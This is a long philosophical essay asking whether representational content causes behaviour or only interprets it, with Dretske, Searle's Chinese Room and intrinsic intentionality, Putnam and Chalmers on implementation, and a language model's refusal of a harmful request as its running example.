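# Does representational content cause behaviour, or only interpret it?

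## Content, cause and explanation

In *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues introduce their experiments with an exchange in which a user asks a language model how to make a bomb and the model answers that it cannot provide that information. One might explain the answer by saying that the model took the request to be harmful, just as one might say that a person reached for a glass because she believed it held water. Both explanations cite an internal state and identify it by what it is about, which philosophers call its representational content, or content. Philosophers have long disagreed over whether the content cited in such explanations is a cause of the behaviour or only an observer's way of describing behaviour that has other causes.

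The disagreement is part of a larger debate about mental causation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003), the original puzzle was how an immaterial soul could move a body. Most philosophers no longer believe in souls, and the puzzle is now about properties. If a thought is an event in the brain, does it move the body because of what it is about, or only because of its physical make-up? Language models raise the same puzzle, but researchers can record all of a model's internal states and change them one at a time.

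### Representation, vehicle and content

A car's fuel gauge is a simple representation, an internal state of a system that stands for something. A float in the tank rises and falls with the petrol, its position alters the current in a circuit, and the current moves a needle. The needle's position is the vehicle, the physical state that does the representing. Its content is that the tank is a quarter full. Vehicle and content can vary separately. A row of lit bars could have the same content as the needle, while a needle at the same angle on the next dial stands for the temperature of the engine. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) gives the example of the letters "barn", which mean a farm building in English and a child in Swedish.

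Now suppose that the float jams, so the needle stays at a quarter while the tank runs dry. The circuit and the needle respond to the float exactly as they did before, but the gauge is wrong about the petrol, and the driver who relies on it is stranded. This possibility of error separates content from mere correlation, because a content sets a condition that the world may or may not meet. Smoke usually goes with fire, but smoke from a theatre's smoke machine is not an error, although a person who takes it as a sign of fire may be mistaken.

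Errors also give content much of its use in explanation. Shea observes that psychologists cite correct representations to explain why behaviour succeeds and incorrect ones to explain why it fails. For example, certain cells in a rat's hippocampus, a brain region, fire according to where the rat is. If they fire as though the rat were somewhere else, it sets off in the wrong direction and misses its food. As Shea points out, this explanation is odd, because whether the firing is correct depends on where the rat is, a fact outside its head that seems to make no difference to how one neuron affects the next.

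Correlation alone cannot explain why the needle's position is about petrol, because the needle also correlates with the current in the circuit and the height of the float. The purposes of designers and drivers determine what a gauge represents. It is less obvious what determines the content of a pattern of activity that forms in a brain, or in a network during training. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) therefore says that any serious theory must explain how a state has one determinate content when it stands in causal or statistical relations to many things. The American philosopher John Searle based his case against computer minds on this contrast between meaning that depends on users and meaning that a state has in its own right.

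### Causing something because of a meaning

Whether a state caused a piece of behaviour is a separate question from whether it did so because of what it is about. The standard illustration comes from the American philosopher Fred Dretske. A soprano sings meaningful words on a high note, and the sound shatters a glass. The words have a meaning, but "their meaning is irrelevant to their having this effect", as Dretske puts it in a sentence quoted in *Dretske and the causality of reasons*. Nonsense syllables at the same pitch and volume would also have shattered it.

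The example depends on a difference between events and their properties. The singing is a single event with many properties, including its pitch, loudness and meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* reserves "efficacy" for events and "relevance" for properties. An event is causally efficacious when it brings something about. One of its properties is causally relevant when the event has that effect because it has that property. A man who slips on a banana peel slips because the peel is slippery, not because it is yellow.

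The same encyclopedia gives an example closer to the worry about minds. Alice sneezes, and Bob catches her cold. The sneeze was both a loud noise and a release of virus. Since these are one event under two descriptions, it is true, though misleading, that the loud noise caused Bob's cold. The loudness was still irrelevant. Similarly, a philosopher who identifies each thought with a brain event has shown only that thoughts have effects. The fact that a thought is about water might be as irrelevant to the arm's movement as the sneeze's loudness was to Bob's cold.

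Whether a property is causally relevant also depends on the effect in question. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a square paperweight lands in soft clay. Its shape explains the shape of the dent, while its mass explains the depth. Similarly, the meaning of the soprano's words is irrelevant to the glass breaking but might be relevant to something else. If she sings that the theatre is on fire and the audience runs for the doors, the meaning clearly seems relevant. A sceptic will reply that the sound moved the listeners' eardrums by its acoustic properties alone, and that each later stage in their brains responded only to physical properties of the stage before it. The glass example cannot settle this dispute, because both sides agree that meaning played no part in breaking the glass.

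Philosophers have proposed tests for relevance, including a three-part test given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Let F be a property of the cause and G a property of the effect.

1. If F had been absent, G would have been absent.
2. If F had been present, G would have been present.
3. F does not merely accompany some other property, H, that does the real work.

The soprano's meaning fails the first condition, since the glass would have broken without it. The third condition is needed because a property can pass the first merely by accompanying the cause. A fire next to a piece of wax gives off both heat and smoke. Without the smoke there would have been no fire, hence no heat, and the wax would have stayed solid, yet the smoke did not melt it. The refusal explanation may have the same problem. Perhaps the model would have complied if its internal state had not been about harm.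 But a state with a different content would presumably have been a different pattern of numbers too, and the numbers alone may have caused the refusal. Even a property that meets all three conditions may not be causally relevant, because the encyclopedia presents them as necessary conditions and not as a full analysis.

One can deny that an explanation has to cite a cause. Dretske disagreed, holding that a theory of meaning could be "rejected at the outset" if it did not make meaning causally relevant. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* argues against him with the example of a man who is leaving on his bicycle to help a friend when his wife asks him to post a letter. On the article's account, his trip to the friend helps to explain why he posted the letter, but her request is what moved him. The article also says that his wife would not have asked had he not been going out, so the trip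 is arguably an earlier cause. This weakens the example, but an explanation can still make behaviour intelligible, or justify it, without establishing which properties produced it.

### Activations, directions and steering

Applying these distinctions to a language model requires a rough understanding of how it works. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the list at every position in the text, using the lists at that position and earlier ones, along with the weights, which are numbers fixed by training. An activation is the list computed at a given layer and position. The network uses the last layer's activation at the last position to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities, picks a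 token, adds it to the text and runs the network again to get the next. An activation of, say, four thousand numbers can be treated as a point in a space of four thousand dimensions. A direction is a line in that space along which some feature of the input appears to vary. One common way to find a direction is to average the activations for each of two sets of inputs, such as harmful and harmless requests, and subtract one average from the other. Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to an activation while the model runs, to see how the output changes. The activation *h* becomes *h* + *αd*, where *d* is the direction and the number *α* sets the strength of the change.

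In the refusal example, the vehicle is an activation or its position along some direction, and the supposed content is that the request is harmful. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), an essay on the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, asks which properties of such a vehicle determine what it represents, such as why it represents cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. Steering alone does not answer that question. It is much better suited to showing that a vehicle has effects, and Zhao and colleagues provide evidence of such effects by steering models along separate directions for harmfulness and for refusal.

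### Four readings of the refusal explanation

"The model refused because it took the request to be harmful" could mean at least four things.

On the *vehicle-only reading*, the activation caused the refusal and its content played no part. The weights acted on the numbers, and the result would have been the same whatever the numbers represented, even if they represented nothing. The word "harmful" identifies the state, just as "plea" could identify the soprano's note that broke the glass. Crane (1992), in *Mental Causation and Mental Reality*, explains the appeal of this reading. When someone in London thinks about Chicago, the thought represents Chicago by standing in some relation to it, and it would seem to require magic for a relation to a distant city to be directly responsible for what the thinker does in London.

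On the *causal-relevance reading*, the state produced the refusal because it was about harm, just as the peel produced the fall because it was slippery. Almost none of its defenders think content is an additional force acting on neurons or transistors, so they have to find a different causal role for it. Dretske looked for that role in the learning that gave the state its control over behaviour.

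The *pattern reading* instead holds that content marks out a range of possible causes, any of which would have led to the same kind of result. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit developed this idea under the name of program explanation. Shea retells their example of a square peg that will not go into a round hole of equal area. The peg's corners lie about 1.25 times the hole's radius from its centre, so they must catch on the rim. On any one attempt, particular bits of wood press against particular bits of the rim, and on Jackson and Pettit's view these do the causing. The squareness guarantees that some bits or other will block the peg. Pettit generalizes the point in *The Program Model, Difference-makers, and the Exclusion Problem*. A higher-level property programs for an effect when its actual realizer, the lower-level state that embodies it on the occasion, gives rise to some version of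 the effect, and any other possible realizer would have done so too. Applied to the refusal, the claim would be that many different activations could amount to taking a request as harmful, and that each would lead to a refusal in some wording.

Finally, on the *interpreter reading*, the content is a description that an observer applies to the model because it makes the model's behaviour easier to follow and predict. Daniel Dennett's work is the usual starting point, though his position is less dismissive than the label suggests. Shea stresses that for Dennett the patterns these descriptions capture are real, whether or not anyone notices them. The description need not correspond to a separate physical item inside the system that carries the content.

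Some of these readings are compatible. One can hold that only vehicles cause anything and also that content marks a pattern among them, which is close to what Jackson and Pettit propose. On the vehicle-only reading, the activation can have a content, but the content does nothing. Shea defends content as explanatorily relevant and stays neutral on whether it is causally efficacious (a term that he, like Jackson and Pettit, applies to properties as well as events). He warns against deciding too quickly in favour of the vehicle. If a description in terms of vehicles displaces the one in terms of content, then a chemical description threatens to displace the one in terms of vehicles, and so on down to fundamental physics, where arguably causation does not figure at all.

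An experiment in which researchers suppress one activation and the refusal disappears is compatible with all four positions. Cases where different vehicles carry the same content, or where the content is mistaken, are more informative. A model might refuse the same dangerous request in English, in Welsh and in a simple cipher, through activations with little in common. It might also refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program, apparently because it misrepresents a harmless request as harmful. Defenders of content will say that "it took the request to be harmful" captures what these refusals share, including the mistaken one. Those who appeal only to vehicles will expect the mechanism in each case to explain the refusal completely.

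These questions about content can be treated separately from consciousness. A person walking down a busy street keeps adjusting her steps to the path and the people around her, and Shea counts the processing behind those adjustments as representational, although much of it happens without awareness. He sets consciousness aside for that reason, and because it brings difficulties of its own. One could therefore hold that a language model's states have content, and even that the content matters causally, without supposing that the model is conscious. Searle would reject this separation, because he held that a state has meaning of its own only if it is the kind of state that could become conscious.

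## Searle's argument that only intrinsic meaning explains behaviour

John Searle (1932–2025), who taught philosophy at the University of California, Berkeley, believed that content causes behaviour in people. If Sally drank because she was thirsty, then in his view her desire caused her to drink because it was a desire to drink. He denied that the same holds for computers. Their states have meaning only because people give it to them, he argued, and meaning of that kind cannot explain what a machine does. He argued this most directly in *The Explanation of Cognition* (1997), a paper on how scientists should explain perception, language and action. He wrote it mainly to oppose the theory that the brain works like a computer, but his argument depends on a claim about computers themselves.

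### Thirst, sentences and lawns

Philosophers call the property of being about something intentionality, a term with no special tie to intending. Searle uses three examples about thirst to separate its real forms from a merely metaphorical one. A thirsty person wants to drink, and her want is about drinking whether or not anyone interprets it that way. This is intrinsic intentionality, which he also calls original. If she says "I am thirsty", her sentence is about something too, since it can be true or false. But those sounds mean what they do only because English speakers use them with that meaning. The sentence has derived intentionality, as do maps, pictures and books. In a drought, a gardener may also say that the lawn is thirsty. The lawn wants nothing, and the remark means roughly that its situation and behaviour resemble a thirsty animal's. Searle calls this as-if intentionality and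 insists that it is not intentionality at all, whereas the derived kind is real and we ascribe it literally.

Searle sorts information in the same way. A person who knows how to get to San Jose has that information regardless of any observer. A book can also contain it, but only relative to people who can interpret the print. Tree rings express no proposition, and they contain information about a tree's age only in the sense that their number varies exactly with its age in years, so someone who knows this can work out the age by counting them. Searle accepts that many people now use "information" for this kind of covariation, and he doesn't object as long as nobody confuses it with aboutness.

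These examples rest on a broader distinction. A banknote has a certain mass and chemical composition whatever anyone thinks of it, but it could not be a ten-pound note unless people used and treated it as money. Searle calls features like this observer-relative. They are real, and they are not arbitrary, since one cannot use just anything as a knife or a chair. The attitudes that support them are not observer-relative, because it is a plain fact about a person that she treats an object as a knife. Derived intentionality, unlike intrinsic intentionality, is observer-relative. On this scheme the content of a fuel gauge is real but derived.

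### Being guided by a rule and fitting one

Searle's second distinction is between rule-guided behaviour, which a rule's content helps to cause, and rule-described behaviour, which only conforms to a rule. When he drives in Britain, he follows the rule "Drive on the left", and the rule's content is part of what causes him to keep left. A stone that falls from a cliff conforms to the rule *s* = ½*gt*², where *s* is the distance it has fallen, *t* is the time since it began to fall and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The formula predicts the stone's position but does not make it fall.

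Searle also uses the stone to warn against a popular style of explanation. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information: the task it performs, the algorithm it uses, and the hardware that carries out the algorithm. One can describe the stone this way too. Its task is to reach the ground in a certain time, its algorithm matches distance to time, and its hardware is rock, earth and air. Cognitive scientists reply that the stone fits a computation without carrying one out, because it contains no representations for the computation to work on. Searle thinks this reply succeeds only if they can say what makes a brain state a representation and what exactly it represents.

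He lists eight features of ordinary rule-following to show how much the driver has that the stone lacks. The first two are that the content of the rule functions causally and that it is specific. In a British car the steering wheel is on the side nearest the centre line, so the rule "Keep the steering wheel nearest the centre line" would predict the driver's behaviour equally well, but Searle says that the driver follows the original rule and not this one. The rule also sets a standard by which the driver can go wrong, it uses concepts that he has, and he could become conscious of it. He can choose to break it, and he will swerve around a pothole despite it. The rule also operates in real time.

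According to Searle, Marr's style of explanation clearly includes only two of the eight, the causal role and the specific content, and he doubts that a system could have those two without the rest. He gives the example of his dog, who was good at catching tennis balls that bounced off a wall. A computational theorist might claim that the dog unconsciously calculated the angle of reflection, the elasticity of the ball and the curve of its flight. Searle's explanation is that the dog tried to get his mouth to where he thought the ball would be, and that he had a skill that the mathematics describes.

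### The five premises

A requirement that Searle calls the causal reality constraint connects the two distinctions. Anyone explaining cognition has to cite "real features of the real world which function causally". Scientists can still cite more than neurons. The driver's rule satisfies the constraint because, on Searle's account, neurons cause its operation, which takes place in the brain at a higher level than any single neuron. He thus treats content as a feature of the brain that can cause behaviour.

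One can set out the argument in five numbered premises, of which the fourth follows from the first three.

1. A causal explanation must cite features that exist independently of the person who gives the explanation and that function causally.
2. Citing content therefore explains behaviour only if the content guides the behaviour and does not merely describe it.
3. Derived content exists only relative to users, and as-if content is not content.
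4. So only intrinsic content can explain what a system itself does.
5. Computers have no intrinsic content.

Searle concludes that content does not explain what a computer itself does. People may find it useful to describe its states as beliefs, instructions or information, but those descriptions do not identify the causes of its behaviour.

The step to the fourth premise needs some defence, because derived content is real. A sign warning of a bull can turn a walker back, but only because she understands it, so the explanation draws on her intrinsic content as well as the sign's derived content. Searle's claim concerns systems with nobody like the walker inside them. Suppose a psychologist explains how a woman recognizes faces by saying that a pattern in her brain carries information about them. If this information is only derived, it must exist relative to someone. If that person is the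 woman, she has to interpret the pattern, and the psychologist has assumed the kind of ability that the theory was meant to explain. Philosophers call this the homunculus fallacy, after the little man such theories in effect place inside the head. If the information exists relative to the psychologist, it is not a fact independent of the theory, so the explanation violates the first premise. Searle allows that economists can give causal explanations in terms of money, since the people who treat it as money are part of what economists study.

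### The Chinese Room

Searle's best-known support for the fifth premise is a thought experiment he published seventeen years earlier in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980). He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese, but the rules let him match symbols by shape and pass certain symbols back in response to others. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch "a story", another "questions", and the symbols he returns "answers". In time his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still does not understand a word of Chinese. He has done everything with the Chinese symbols that a computer running the same program would do, so running the program is not enough for understanding.

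Searle's immediate target was the work of Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about simple stories. Given a story about a man who stormed out of a restaurant after his hamburger arrived burnt, such a program could report that he had not eaten it, although the story never said so. Searle argued that the program had syntax (rules that apply to symbols according to their form) but no semantics (the symbols were not about anything for the machine). He wrote that whatever aboutness a computer seems to have is in the minds of its programmers and users.

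The fifth premise is narrower than it sounds. Searle regarded brains as machines and thought that other machines might have minds. In the introduction to *Consciousness and Language*, Searle (2002) adds that an engineer could in principle build a thinking brain from entirely nonbiological materials, if that brain duplicated a real brain's relevant causal powers. Similarly, an aeroplane can fly without feathers if it has enough power to overcome gravity. If the thought experiment works, it therefore shows only that running a program does not give a computer intrinsic content. To conclude that a given computer has no intrinsic content at all, one must also claim that its circuits lack the relevant powers. Searle left it to science to discover which materials could have those powers. Whether the fifth premise holds for language models is a further question.

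The Chinese Room and Searle's 1997 argument have different conclusions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the narrow conclusion of the thought experiment is that programming a computer cannot produce real understanding. The 1997 argument is about what content can explain, and its first four premises do not mention programs. Someone could accept that computers have only derived content but reject the fourth premise, holding that derived content sometimes explains their behaviour. Someone could also agree that only intrinsic content explains behaviour but insist that the right program would produce intrinsic content.

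### Whether a computer has symbols at all

In 1980 Searle assumed that computers at least manipulate symbols. He withdrew this assumption in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, his 1990 presidential address to the Pacific Division of the American Philosophical Association. He said the Chinese Room argument had shown that semantics is not intrinsic to syntax. He now argued that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics" either, and said he should have seen this ten years earlier.

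Searle begins with Alan Turing's definition of computation. A Turing machine reads a tape, rewrites 0s as 1s and 1s as 0s, and moves the tape one square at a time, according to a program. A home computer physically contains voltages, and engineers have agreed to count one level as 0 and another as 1. Almost anything else would serve. The philosopher Ned Block described logic gates made of cats, mice and cheese, and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined a flock of pigeons pecking as a Turing machine. Defenders of the computer model liked this flexibility and compared it to making a carburettor from brass or steel. Searle replies that a carburettor must produce a particular physical effect, which limits what it can be made from, whereas a computer only requires that someone can assign 0s and 1s to its states and to the changes between them.

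Searle drew two consequences. The first was that everything is a computer. He argued that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same formal structure as the program. A big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs. Searle put little weight on this result. He thought a stricter definition of computation, perhaps one requiring the right causal relations between a program's states, would probably rule out the wall.

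The second consequence, which Searle considered worse, is that a stricter definition would not make computation a physical feature like mass. He compared symbols with chairs. Explorers might find a rock shaped like a chair, but it would not function as a chair unless somebody had used or regarded it as one. Similarly, a scientist might find a pattern in the brain that matched the pattern of a running program, but whether it counted as a computation would depend on an interpreter. In 1997 Searle made the same point with the falling stone. A person who drops the stone from a cliff, times its fall with a stopwatch and uses the formula to work out the cliff's height has made the stone into a simple computer without changing anything about it.

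Cognitive scientists had a way of avoiding the interpreter. In Searle's retelling, when a machine multiplies six by eight, it is as if a clever little man inside knew how to multiply. Beneath him is a less clever one who can only add, then one who can only convert numbers into binary, and at the bottom a crowd who can only write and erase 0s and 1s. This last job is so simple that a switch can do it, so the theorist no longer needs any little men. Searle objects that the switch does not write 0s and 1s either, except for someone who reads its positions as digits. He sees no reason to treat the multiplication as a matter of interpretation and the binary digits as a matter of fact. The users of a computer in a shop supply the interpretation, but a brain has no user to do so.

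Searle concludes that "the 0's and 1's as such have no causal powers". The voltage that counts as a 1 has effects, as the soprano's note did, but those effects depend on the voltage's physical properties. If engineers swapped the labels 0 and 1, the current would flow exactly as before. Searle infers that a program has no causal powers beyond those of the medium that runs it. This goes further than the five premises, on which a computer's states cause nothing by virtue of their meaning. In the 1990 address, he adds that the states cause nothing by virtue of being symbols either.

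### Turing's clerks and the vi editor

Searle recognized one kind of computer in which a program is a cause. When Turing wrote about computing in the mid-twentieth century, "computer" could still mean a person who computes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Turing wrote programs in English for such workers during the Second World War, and they did not need to know what the programs were doing. Someone who does long division by deliberately following the steps is a computer in this sense. Searle says that her program exists at a level of its own and acts as a cause there, because she is conscious of the rules and they explain what she writes down. An engineer can program a machine to do the same division and produce the same digits. On Searle's account, the machine follows no rules, although its designers have made it behave exactly as if it did.

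The algorithm and the results are the same in both cases, so the comparison isolates the difference Searle thinks matters. It also limits what an explanation of the human case can cite. Turing devised a chess program that a person could carry out on paper without knowing how to play chess. By Searle's standard, instructions such as "write this symbol after that one" would guide the person, because she understands them. An explanation that cited a threat to the queen would only describe what the person wrote, unless it referred to Turing's intentions.

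Searle saw that everyday talk about computers presents a problem for him. A user may explain an odd result by saying that the machine is running the text editor vi and not its rival emacs, which looks like an ordinary causal explanation that cites a program. Searle gives two reasons why this explanation works. A person who knows that a machine's states follow a certain pattern knows that something is causing the pattern, and can predict later stages from earlier ones. She also knows that someone programmed the machine, so she can appeal to that person's intentions. Searle compares this to saying that a novel opens with a remark about happy families, and has no long passages about a group of brothers, because it is Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina* and not Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. This is informative because it directs us to an author who chose the words.

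Searle thinks neither reason helps a theory of the brain. Nobody programmed the brain, so there are no programmer's intentions to cite. The pattern remains, but identifying a pattern does not explain how the system produces it. Searle points out that the word processor he was typing on simulated a mechanical typewriter, but nobody would conclude that typewriters work by running word-processing software. He also cites a study of the frog's visual system, which described nerve fibres that fire when a sharp edge moves into view and stops. Once researchers understood how the fibres worked, he says, they had no need to ask which program the frog was running.

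### Aspectual shape and consciousness

On the fourth premise, only intrinsic content can explain behaviour, so the argument needs an account of which states have it. Searle's answer is the connection principle, which holds that every unconscious state with intrinsic intentionality must be accessible to consciousness in principle. Searle (1990) introduced the principle under that name in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science* and defended it again in his 1992 book *The Rediscovery of the Mind*.

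Searle's argument starts from the claim that every thought represents its object in some particular way, which he calls its aspectual shape. Kriegel (2003), in *Is Intentionality Dependent upon Consciousness?*, illustrates this with the planet Venus, which is both the evening star and the morning star. A person can believe that the evening star is beautiful without believing that the morning star is. The driver who followed "Drive on the left" rather than the equivalent rule about the steering wheel is another example.

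Suppose this person is now thinking about something else. She still believes that the evening star is beautiful, but not consciously. Ludwig (1993), in *A Dilemma for Searle's Argument for the Connection Principle*, reconstructs Searle's reasoning from here. While the belief is unconscious, it consists only of the state of her neurons. We could not learn from even a complete description of her neurons that she is thinking of Venus as the evening star. The belief still has that aspect, so it must get it from a relation to something else. Searle can find only one candidate, the conscious thought that the neurons could produce, in which she would think of Venus in just that way. If a state could never become conscious, nothing would make it represent its object under one aspect rather than another, so it would have no intrinsic content.

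Searle's phrase "in principle" covers cases such as blindsight, in which people respond to things in a part of the visual field where they report seeing nothing. Damage prevents the content from reaching consciousness, but he counts it as the sort of content that could be conscious. Ludwig accepts the principle but thinks Searle's argument for it either begs the question or proves too much. Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, complain that the principle is too unclear to be worth arguing about.

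The principle explains why Searle regarded so much of cognitive science as description, since many of its theories cite rules that no one could become aware of following. According to Proust's review of *Consciousness and Language*, he held that only states that are or could be conscious have a causal role as mental states. For the others he recommended inverting the explanation, as Darwin did in biology. Fish have their shape because of their genes, not in order to survive in water, and fish with that shape survive better. Searle treats the reflex that steadies our gaze in the same way. When the head turns, the eyes move by an equal amount in the opposite direction. A rule can describe this useful pattern, but a mechanism in the brain produces it, and animals with such a mechanism see more steadily and are more likely to survive.

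### The refusal on Searle's premises

Suppose someone asks a librarian how to make a bomb, and she declines to help because she believes the request is harmful. Searle would accept this as a causal explanation, because her belief is about harm whether or not anyone interprets it that way, she could become conscious of it, and its content guides what she does.

The argument would give a different account of a language model that refuses the same request. By the first two premises, "it took the request to be harmful" explains the refusal only if the model has a state that is about harm regardless of who offers the explanation, and only if that content guides the output. By the fifth premise, the model has no such state. Researchers may find a direction in its activations that varies with the harmfulness of requests and label it accordingly. By the third premise, that direction is about harm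 only in a derived sense, relative to the people who interpret it, or only in the as-if sense in which a lawn is thirsty. The label may be apt and help researchers predict refusals, but by the fourth premise it does not explain why the model refused.

Steering would not change this verdict. If steering makes the model refuse harmless requests, researchers have shown that something in the model functions causally, which is half of what the causal reality constraint requires. Searle would still ask what makes the thing they changed a representation of harm. Harmful requests are mostly also requests that people usually refuse and that contain certain kinds of words, so the direction researchers changed might vary with all three, just as one way of driving fits both the rule about the left and the rule about the steering wheel. Searle would settle the librarian's case by what she consciously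 thinks or could think. If nothing in the model could become conscious, the connection principle implies that there is no intrinsic fact about which of the three its state represents.

Two kinds of causal explanation would remain. One describes the electrical processes that led from the typed request to the printed refusal. The other, as with the vi editor, cites the model's developers, who wanted it to refuse such requests and trained it to do so. The concept of harm helps explain the refusal in this second case, but as part of the developers' thoughts, not the model's.

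Searle's 1990 address also rules out the vehicle-only reading if the vehicle is a list of numbers. A chip contains numbers only in the sense that it contains 0s and 1s. If symbols depend on an interpreter, then so does the activation, and a strict account of what caused the refusal would have to mention only the physical states of the hardware, not harm or numbers.

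## Whether a computer's symbols depend on an observer

Searle's remark that his wall was running WordStar raises the question of what it takes for a physical object to run a program. If matching the object's states to the program's were enough, "this machine is running WordStar" would be as true of the wall as of the computer, and would explain nothing about either. Hilary Putnam had argued for a similar conclusion in more detail in 1988. Chalmers (1996) replied to both in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*

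### A rock with two states

Putnam's argument concerns finite-state automata, which are abstract machines with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. One such automaton has two states, A and B, and always moves from A to B and from B to A. Over seven minutes it goes through ABABABA. A rock's exact physical condition never repeats, so we can give its condition in each minute between 12:00 and 12:07 a separate name, from *s*₁ to *s*₇. If we define *a* as "*s*₁ or *s*₃ or *s*₅ or *s*₇" and *b* as "*s*₂ or *s*₄ or *s*₆", the rock has gone through *abababa*. Putnam concluded that the rock had implemented the automaton. The same method works for any automaton that takes no input.

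Chalmers objects that a rule such as "A leads to B" requires that the object would go into the state matched to B whenever it was in the state matched to A, not just that it did so once. If a lorry had driven past at 12:03, the rock might have ended up in a condition that was neither *a* nor *b*. An automaton may also have rules for states it never enters on a given run, and Putnam's recipe doesn't match those states to anything in the rock.

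Chalmers then shows that Putnam could repair the argument. If the rock contains a clock (a part that goes through a series of states whatever happens around it) and a dial (a part that stays wherever someone sets it), it has enough reliable states to satisfy every rule of any automaton that takes no input. Chalmers takes this to show that such automata are too simple to describe a mind, since each one, once started, can only go through a fixed sequence of states.

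Inputs make the task harder. Let the two-state machine change state when someone taps it and otherwise stay as it is.

| Current state | Next state if nobody taps | Next state after a tap |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | B |
| B | B | A |

A machine that switches between states A and B at each tap, starting in A, goes through A, B, A, A, B if someone taps in the first, second and fourth minutes. We could label a rock's conditions afterwards to fit this sequence. But a real implementation would also have gone into B if someone had tapped in the third minute, and we can't tell whether the rock would have done so from labels based only on what it did.

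A rock can pass even this test if each tap leaves a mark on it. We can call an even number of marks A and an odd number B, and the rock then satisfies all four rules. Chalmers shows that any object with a dial and a record of its inputs implements every automaton that has the same input-output behaviour as the object. With these additions, a device that always outputs zero would implement a machine that checks whether each number is prime and then outputs zero regardless of the result.

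Chalmers's solution is to use automata whose states have several components. Each component must correspond to a separate region of the object, and its next value depends on the current values of the others. An object could satisfy this definition trivially only if every region kept a record of all the regions at the previous step. With three regions, the records would triple in length at each step, and after 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long as at the start. No wall keeps such records, but Chalmers admits that his definition still lets in impossibly large objects that would, and he leaves it to others to find the condition that would exclude them.

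Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker version of Putnam's result: every open system implements an automaton's trace, the series of states the automaton goes through on one run. This result may matter for consciousness. Chalmers mentions an argument by Tim Maudlin that disabling an idle part of a system, one that would have acted only in other circumstances, could hardly remove an experience the system is having now. The result matters less for explaining behaviour, because someone who asks why pressing a key deleted a line wants to know what would have happened under another program or with another key, and a trace does not contain that information.

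### What the observer chooses

Searle expected an answer of this kind. In a passage from his 1992 book, quoted in White's *Observer Relativity, Physical Properties and Computation*, he accepted that a better definition would require a causal structure "sufficient to warrant counterfactuals". He thought this would not help, because someone would still have to assign the computational roles.

An example from Ned Block, repeated in *Cognitivism and Explanatory Relativity* (1998), helps in judging this reply. An electrical gate has two inputs and one output, each of which can be at 4 or 7 volts. The output is at 4 volts when both inputs are, and at 7 volts otherwise. If 4 volts counts as 1, this is an AND gate, because it gives a 1 only when both inputs are 1. If 7 volts counts as 1, the same gate is an OR gate, because it gives a 1 when either input is 1. Searle is right that the voltages don't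 determine which it is. But the output depends on the inputs in the same way under either labelling, and would do so even if nobody had labelled anything.

Chalmers accepts that computational descriptions are observer-relative in a weak sense. Most objects implement several automata, and an observer chooses which to describe, but whether the object fits that description is a matter of fact. Shagrir, in *Computation Implementation Cognition*, thinks that cases where one system implements several automata at once are a problem for the thesis that implementing the right automaton is enough for having a mind. They are not a problem for the weaker claim that a computer's states cause one another in a definite pattern.

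Searle also replied that such a pattern has no causal powers beyond those of the hardware. Yet according to *Cognitivism and Explanatory Relativity*, he held that solidity and liquidity have no powers distinct from those of the underlying particles, but denied that this leaves them without effects. The article casts doubt on whether these two claims are consistent. If they are, then by the same reasoning a causal pattern in a chip can have effects too. Searle's argument therefore succeeds against the labels 0 and 1 but not against the pattern, and an activation in a neural network, understood as part of such a pattern, can be a cause. Searle was more cautious in a reply in *The New York Review of Books*, where he said only that nobody had yet given a clear sense to the question of whether brains are intrinsically digital computers.

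None of this gives a computer any content. In 1997 Searle claimed that marks can be symbols only if they have a meaning, so syntax requires semantics. Piccinini (2008) rejects this in *Computation without Representation*. He holds that a state is computational because of its function in a mechanism, which we can specify without mentioning what the state means. If he is right, we can explain a computer's output by its program without an interpreter, but also without attributing any content to the computer. His account would not challenge the fifth premise, that computers have no intrinsic content. Chalmers would also reject that premise. He suggests that the Chinese Room contains two causal systems, the man's brain and the slips of paper, and that we should expect each to have a mind. This depends on the claim that the right causal organization produces a mind, which he calls plausible but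 not obvious.

### Three senses of "intrinsic"

Searle says that syntax is not intrinsic to physics and that meaning is not intrinsic to computers. Endicott (1996), in *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity*, complains that Searle uses "intrinsic" in at least three ways. A property may be intrinsic because lower-level properties determine it, because we can define it in physical terms, or because it is real and not merely derived, as-if or observer-relative.

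Searle's view of consciousness implies that it is intrinsic in two of Endicott's senses but not in the third. He held that processes in the brain cause consciousness and that it is real, but that no description in terms of neurons captures what it is. Yet Searle begins his summary of his 1990 address with the point that "symbol" and "same symbol" are not defined by physical features, and infers that symbols are observer-relative. If that inference were valid, consciousness would be observer-relative too.

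White traces the mistake to the way explanations in general depend on how we describe things. Aristotle remarked that a doctor who builds a house does so as a builder, not as a doctor, even though the doctor and the builder are the same man. Philosophers call this sensitivity to description intensionality (with an *s*, distinct from intentionality). Whether an object counts as running a program depends on description in this way, but so does much of physics. A physicist can explain the melting of an ice cube by the increase in its entropy, which depends on which large-scale variables, such as temperature and pressure, the physicist has chosen to track. The ice melts whichever variables the physicist chooses. White quotes the physicists Cosma Shalizi and Christopher Moore, who observe that if entropy were only a measure of someone's uncertainty, "an ice-cube melts when I become sufficiently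 ignorant of it".

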